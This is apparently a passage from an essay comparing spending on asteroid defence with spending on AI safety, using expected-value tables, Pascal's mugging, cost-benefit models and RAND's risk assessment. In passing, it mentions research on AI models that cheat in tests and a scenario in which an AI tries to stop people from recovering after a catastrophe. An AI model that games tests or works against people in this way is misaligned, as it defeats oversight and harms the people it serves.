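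Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes between low objective chances, such as the chance of drawing a particular ticket from a drum, and low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. Someone who rounded down only the low credences could dismiss the mugger without ignoring the measured chance of an asteroid impact. But a credence of 2% is far above every threshold that Buffon, Condorcet or Monton proposed. A doctor who thought there was a 2% chance that a lump was a cancer, and that half of patients with that cancer died, would reasonably order a test.

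*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes. To tell whether an argument is really a Pascal's mugging, it helps to keep the stakes fixed, for example at the 8 billion people now alive, and see whether the argument still works.

| Source of the risk | Credence in the story | Chance of extinction if it is true | Expected deaths |
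|---|---|---|---|
| AI model, doubted | 2% | 50% | 80 million |
| AI model, almost dismissed | 1 in a million | 50% | 4,000 |
| A mugger who threatens everyone | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 100% | Less than one in a million |

In the first two rows, the credence greatly affects how much anyone should spend, so it is worth arguing about. The mugger can reach a large expected loss only by adding more victims. The argument for AI safety takes the same form if a supporter concedes that the risk is one in a billion, then claims that 10^24 future lives are at stake. The expected loss is then 10^15 lives, and it would still be a billion if the risk were a million times smaller. An argument, even one in a respectable research paper, becomes a mugging when the stakes are so large that no plausible change in the probability could affect the decision.

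The forecaster must also be able to defend the 2%. People trying to be modest often give a small round percentage to anything unfamiliar, as titotal's friend did with Yellowstone. But someone who gave 1% to each of 200 unrelated stories about the end of the world would have to accept an 87% chance that at least one was true. A forecaster should therefore have a reason to rate a speculative model above the other stories before giving it 2%. For AI, the reasons include companies' efforts to build more capable agents and the failures researchers have already found in tests. These justify more credence than a stranger's word does, but they don't determine whether the right figure is 2% or 0.2%.

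The forecaster should also give weight to speculative models in which a safety measure causes harm. If a measure has a 2% chance of preventing a disaster and a 1% chance of causing an equally bad one, for instance by handing control of AI to a dictator, the second possibility cancels half of the expected benefit. Counting only the first would exaggerate the case for the measure, even if the arithmetic were correct.

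Asteroid surveys do well by this standard, although their chance of saving humanity is minute. Each large asteroid that astronomers find and rule out as a threat lowers the value of looking further. If they found one on course for Earth, the case for spending money would become overwhelming. In Pascal's mugging, the victim can't check any part of the mugger's claim before handing over the wallet.

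## How does the size of a risk become a priority?

According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, the American judge Richard Posner proposed in a 2004 book that spending on preventing a disaster should equal the disaster's cost multiplied by its probability. Posner wanted to show that governments were neglecting such threats, and the United States was then spending only about $4 million a year on finding asteroids. But his rule doesn't account for whether the money would reduce the risk. By Ord's figures, the risk from supervolcanoes is a hundred times that from asteroids and comets, yet nobody knows how to stop an eruption, so even a huge prevention budget wouldn't reduce the risk.

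Priority depends on how much risk the next unit of money removes:

risk removed = size of the risk × fraction of it that the money removes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that $1 billion would halve a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid ends humanity this century. That would reduce the risk by 1 in 2 million. The table shows how much the same $1 billion would have to reduce the risk from AI to do as much good.

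| Risk from AI this century | Cut needed to match the asteroid programme |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005% of its size |
| 0.1% | 0.05% of its size |
| 0.01% | 0.5% of its size |
| 1 in a million | Half |

Someone who puts the AI risk at 1% should therefore prefer to spend the $1 billion on reducing it, unless they think the spending would have almost no effect. At 0.01% the choice is harder, because it isn't obvious that the money would remove even half a percent of the risk. Two people whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 can still agree on the priority if the one with the lower estimate thinks the money would remove a fraction of the risk 100 times larger. The spending could also increase the risk, if it helped companies build dangerous systems sooner.

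### Matheny's $2.50

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Jason Matheny (2007) made one of the first formal estimates for asteroids. He imagined a $20 billion detection and deflection programme that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. He assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, giving it a total lifespan about as long as that of *Homo erectus*, with a population of 10 billion.

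10 billion people × 1.6 million years = 16 quadrillion life-years

16 quadrillion × 1 in 2 million = 8 billion life-years saved

$20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50 per life-year

The Lifeboat Foundation, where Matheny was an adviser, called this a convincing return on investment. Nearly all of that return comes from counting people who do not exist yet. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, and assume they live another 40 years on average, the same programme saves 160,000 life-years at $125,000 each, 50,000 times the original cost per life-year.

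Putting a price on future lives can justify almost any budget. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation that values 3 quadrillion future lives at $50,000 each, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. The writer it quotes concludes that spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defence, more than nine times the size of the world economy, would make economic sense. That sum implies a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction every year, about 500 times Matheny's figure. Matheny's probability would justify $1.5 trillion a year, which is still far more than any government would spend.

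### What $100 buys

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compared asteroid detection with work on AI, using the assumptions that Kosonen applied to a $10,000 donation. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that the most important effects of what people do today are on the far future, so they had to estimate how many people will ever live. Their main estimate is 10^24, but they also tried 10^18 and a "restricted" 10^14, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and that no digital minds ever exist.

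| Programme | Risk removed per $100 | Lives saved per $100, main estimate | Lives saved per $100, restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012, $71 million | 5 × 10^−16 | 500 million | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining asteroids over 10 km, $1.2 billion | 3 × 10^−19 | 300,000 | 0.00003 |
| AI safety and policy, $1 billion | 10^−12 | 1 trillion | 100 |

For comparison, $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves an estimated 0.025 lives. Work on AI risk saves more lives per dollar than bednets on every estimate of the future population. Finding the remaining asteroids does so only if the future population is much larger than the restricted estimate.

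The first two rows show how quickly returns can diminish. Because the early survey found most of the large asteroids, it removed over 1,500 times as much risk per dollar as finding the last few would. The cost and effect of that search come from Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, which builds on Matheny's work.

By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending on AI safety reduces risk about 3.6 million times as much per dollar as searching for the remaining asteroids. They put the risk from AI at 0.1%, which is 15 million times their figure for extinction by an undiscovered asteroid over 10 km. They assume that the asteroid programme would remove a larger share of its risk (5% against 1%), which lowers the ratio to 3 million, and that the AI programme would cost slightly less, which raises it to 3.6 million. AI's advantage therefore comes from the size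 of the risk.

They admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. The 1% is their own judgement, which they present as conservative. The asteroid figures are only partly better supported, because nobody has tried to deflect a 10 km asteroid and the 5% depends on assumptions about deflection and food stockpiles.

If we count only people alive today, work to reduce AI risk saves 0.008 lives per $100 on these figures, about a third as many as bednets. It saves more lives than bednets if the AI risk is above roughly 0.3% and $1 billion still removes 1% of it. The tournament superforecasters' median estimate is 0.38% by 2100, just above that threshold. Finding the remaining large asteroids costs about $45 billion per life saved.

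### What governments would pay for their own citizens

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think governments can't base policy on the value of an enormous future, because most voters would reject the sacrifices this seems to demand. They also object to how Matheny mixes methods, counting future generations but judging the result by the thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their paper, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, counts only American lives and values them as US agencies do when they decide on road safety or pollution rules.

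"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" assesses a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The paper assumes that the package would lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a disaster would kill at least five ninths of humanity, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a cautious $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Future benefits count for less than present ones, and discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate US agencies use, reduces the total to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

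The weak step is the estimate that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Both figures are judgements about the whole package, most of which is for pandemics. The AI measures would cost up to $10 billion. By the same method, they would be worth that cost if they lowered the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000.

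Shulman and Thornley leave out asteroids, but their method is easy to apply to them. The chance that an asteroid wider than 1 km hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.2 million per decade. Suppose, very pessimistically, that every such impact would kill five ninths of humanity. Eliminating the risk would then save about 150 expected American lives per decade. At $11.8 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's main figure, that is worth about $180 million a year before discounting. Asteroid defence also prevents smaller disasters and protects other countries, so this isn't a limit on what the United States should spend. But it suggests that the danger of a global catastrophe justifies a modest programme at most.

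In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates much larger sums for reducing AI risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

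In Jones's model, people choose how much income to give up each year to reduce a single danger that arrives at the end of the period. In the main version, the risk of extinction in ten years is 1%. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. In this version, Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

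| Version of the model | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random values for the uncertain numbers. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third of them.

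Roughly speaking, spending is worthwhile in the model only if this product is greater than 1:

(share of the removable risk that a year's output eliminates) × (number of years) × (value of removing it, in years of output)

The main version gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best policy is to spend nothing. If the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% is spread evenly up to 2100, it comes to about 0.05% per decade, which is too low to justify any spending in the main version. If it all falls in the next ten years, the product is about 1.1 and some spending is worthwhile. So people who agree on the total risk from AI can still disagree about the budget because they expect the danger at different times.

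Jones has no data on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and the model doesn't specify what to buy. 15.8% of US output is nearly $5 trillion a year, and it is hard to see how safety researchers could use anywhere near that much. Jones's result is better evidence that current spending is too low than that any particular large sum is right.

### Current spending

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (*Risks*, 2025) cites an estimate that the world spent around $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and billions on making AI more capable. A newspaper column in DT Next puts more recent spending at 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified. If that amount is 1% of US output, or about $300 billion, the spending is roughly $90 million a year.

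In the mid-2020s, NASA requested roughly $250 million a year for planetary defence, most of it for the NEO Surveyor telescope. On these figures, work on asteroids receives more money than work on AI risk, although nearly everyone who has estimated both dangers thinks AI is the greater one. The comparison is rough because AI companies also employ safety researchers, and much of their work makes products more reliable as well as less dangerous, so it could be counted as either safety spending or product development.

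Low spending on a subject is a reason to expect good returns, because the first funders can choose the most promising projects. But a subject may be neglected because nobody has good projects to offer.

### Measured results and disputed ones

Asteroid surveys have the clearest record of any work on extinction risk. Astronomers can calculate how much their surveys have lowered the danger, and they have measured how much the DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's motion by hitting it. A large asteroid would be far harder to move, but anyone can see whether asteroid defence is making progress.

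Researchers can measure whether a training method makes an AI model cheat less in tests, but not how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe ten years later, when companies will be using different models. Outside experts can also agree that the present risk is low while doubting that the safeguards are the reason, as METR's October review of Anthropic showed.

Slowing AI development is another disputed measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a company delays training its next model by six weeks, but its smaller experiments continue and its competitors don't wait. Dangerous capabilities might then arrive only two or three days later.

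Six weeks is 42 days, so about 94% of the delay would have no effect on when the danger arrives. But the company's staff might still fix safety problems in those six weeks, and other companies might follow its example.

Even a delay of two or three days could matter if extra time to prepare is valuable. Suppose a year of extra preparation would cut a 1% AI risk by a tenth, and that shorter delays help in proportion. Two and a half days would then cut the risk by about 0.07% of its size, an absolute reduction of about 1 in 150,000. That is 14 times the reduction from the imaginary asteroid programme. The conclusion depends entirely on these assumptions, and nobody knows how to check the one-tenth figure. The calculation also leaves out the delay's downsides, including the risk that a less careful company takes the lead.

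The break-even table has the same problem. An AI project can easily have no effect, but the table makes the required effect look so tiny that people may conclude any sensible-sounding project must achieve it.

### If the danger never ends

Matheny's result and those of Greaves and MacAskill depend on humanity having a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should not expect such a future. If the danger stays high, surviving one threat gains humanity little, because it will probably succumb to another soon afterwards.

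To see why, suppose the existential risk is the same in every century. Call it *r*. If humanity gets through the present century, the number of further centuries it can expect to survive is

(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If humanity survives this century and every later century carries Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, it would last another 5 centuries on average. At his natural risk of 1 in 10,000, it would last another 9,999. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point raises the chance of getting those centuries by one percentage point. That is worth about 5 years on average at the higher risk and about 10,000 years at the lower one. The cut is therefore worth less if we expect more risk in later centuries.

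The formula also implies that removing all of this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would add exactly one century on average, whether the risk had been 1% or 50%. A higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, the article in *Risks*, seems to have found an example of this without recognising it. It calculates the benefit of halving, from 2026 to 2125, all risks that are at least partly human-made. At the risk levels its chosen experts estimate, the gain is 35 to 49 years of human survival. The paper reports surprise that this gain hardly changed when humanity's possible future was shortened from 1.6 million years to 10,000. Thorstad's reasoning explains why. Halving the risk for a century gains at most about half a century if the risk then returns to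 its previous level.

The article's dollar values are less reliable. It gives the benefit as $1,315 to $1,831 trillion in one place and $3,582 to $4,988 trillion in another. Multiplying its life-years by its own figure for output per person gives about $3,900 to $5,400 trillion, so the higher range fits its assumptions better. The article also calculates what halving the risk would be worth without addressing whether anyone could do it or how much it would cost.

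The usual reply to Thorstad is that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, which will end once it has learned to control its technology or settled other planets. The table is based on a risk of 1 in 6 this century and for some time afterwards, which then falls permanently to 1 in 10,000 per century.

| How long the high risk lasts after this century | Further centuries expected if humanity survives this one | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one percentage point |
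|---|---|---|
| It ends at once | 9,999 | 10,000 years |
| 1 century | 8,333 | 8,300 years |
| 10 centuries | 1,619 | 1,600 years |
| 50 centuries | 6 | 6 years |
| Forever | 5 | 5 years |

The reply therefore works only if the risk falls a long way and fairly soon, which Thorstad thinks is a questionable empirical assumption. AI gives some reason to believe it, since Ord and others expect the risk to come with a particular transition. But surviving that transition could leave humanity with AI systems that help manage other dangers, or with better tools for making weapons, and nobody has strong evidence about how high the risk will be in 2300.

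This dispute matters a great deal to the choice between AI safety and bednets, but it hardly affects the choice between AI and asteroids, because removing a percentage point of extinction risk this century is worth the same whichever hazard it came from. It also has little effect on the calculations by Shulman and Thornley or by Jones, which mostly count people who are already alive.

### RAND's comparison for the US government

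In 2022, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. They asked the research organisation RAND for help. RAND's resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, published in October 2024, covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

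For each of the six threats, RAND describes the worst consequences, how good the evidence is and whether the risk will change in the next decade. It gives frequencies where there is evidence for them, but it does not rank the threats by probability.

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, but hard to say by how much |
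| Asteroids and comets | A 3 km object about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Rising |
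| Pandemics | Human behaviour makes them more likely | Strong for natural ones, little for engineered ones | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | A super-eruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, poor on when, where and global effects | Steady or falling |

It also charts examples of each threat by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the damage. This avoids comparing a counted frequency for asteroids with a guess about AI as though they were the same kind of number. The advice therefore differs by threat. RAND recommends that governments make plans and strategies where the evidence is good enough, fund research where it is not, and adapt their planning to uncertainty that research can't remove.

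The approach can't settle how to divide a budget. A government that knows the evidence on AI is poor still has to decide whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion on improving it, and that decision depends partly on how large it thinks the risk might be. The approach could also lead officials to favor the threats they understand best, because it is easier to plan for an asteroid than for a kind of AI system that nobody has built.

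RAND's list of possible measures is perhaps more useful than its chart. RAND finds no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, which leaves warning, evacuation and replacing lost supplies. For AI, it lists no measures to help with response and recovery, because it is too unclear what people would be recovering from. Prevention therefore matters much more for AI than for supervolcanoes, where preparation is much more important.

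### The case for a mixed portfolio

The main reason to spend anything on asteroids, when AI safety looks like a much better use of money, is diminishing returns. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove 1% of a 1% risk, or 1 in 10,000, and each further billion would remove half as much as the one before. The first billion spent on asteroids would remove 1 in 2 million, as in the earlier example. The eighth billion for AI would remove about 1 in 1.3 million, which is still better than asteroids, but the ninth would remove only about 1 in 2.6 million. With $9 billion to spend, the best plan is therefore $8 billion for AI and $1 billion for asteroids.

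These numbers are invented, but the rule is general. Money should go to whichever project would remove the most risk next, and that changes as the best projects are funded. So even someone who thinks AI is 10,000 times as dangerous as asteroids may be right to spend a little on asteroids and much more on AI. Asteroid surveys also protect cities from smaller impacts, a benefit that these extinction figures don't include.

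Uncertainty by itself is a weaker reason to divide the money. Suppose the first billion for AI has a 99% chance of achieving nothing and a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000. On average it lowers the risk by 1 in a million, which is still twice as much as the asteroid programme does. People who care only about the average should spend the billion on AI, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. A government may reasonably want some programmes to produce results voters can see, but that is a different aim from removing as much risk as possible.

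Some measures help against several hazards, so they avoid the choice between them. Food reserves, or ways of growing food without much sunlight, would help after an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, favour studying these risks together, and shared measures are one practical reason to do so. An analyst who looks only at asteroids will undervalue a food reserve, since most of its benefit comes from other disasters. Such measures would do much less against an AI system that was trying to stop people from recovering.

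Research belongs in the portfolio too, especially when a measure might backfire. Suppose an AI measure has an even chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 10,000 or raising it by the same amount. On average it achieves nothing, so the asteroid programme is the better choice. But if a study could reliably find out whether the measure would raise or lower the risk, the government could fund it when it helps and the asteroid programme when it doesn't. The average reduction would then be about 1 in 20,000, a hundred times what the asteroid programme achieves alone.
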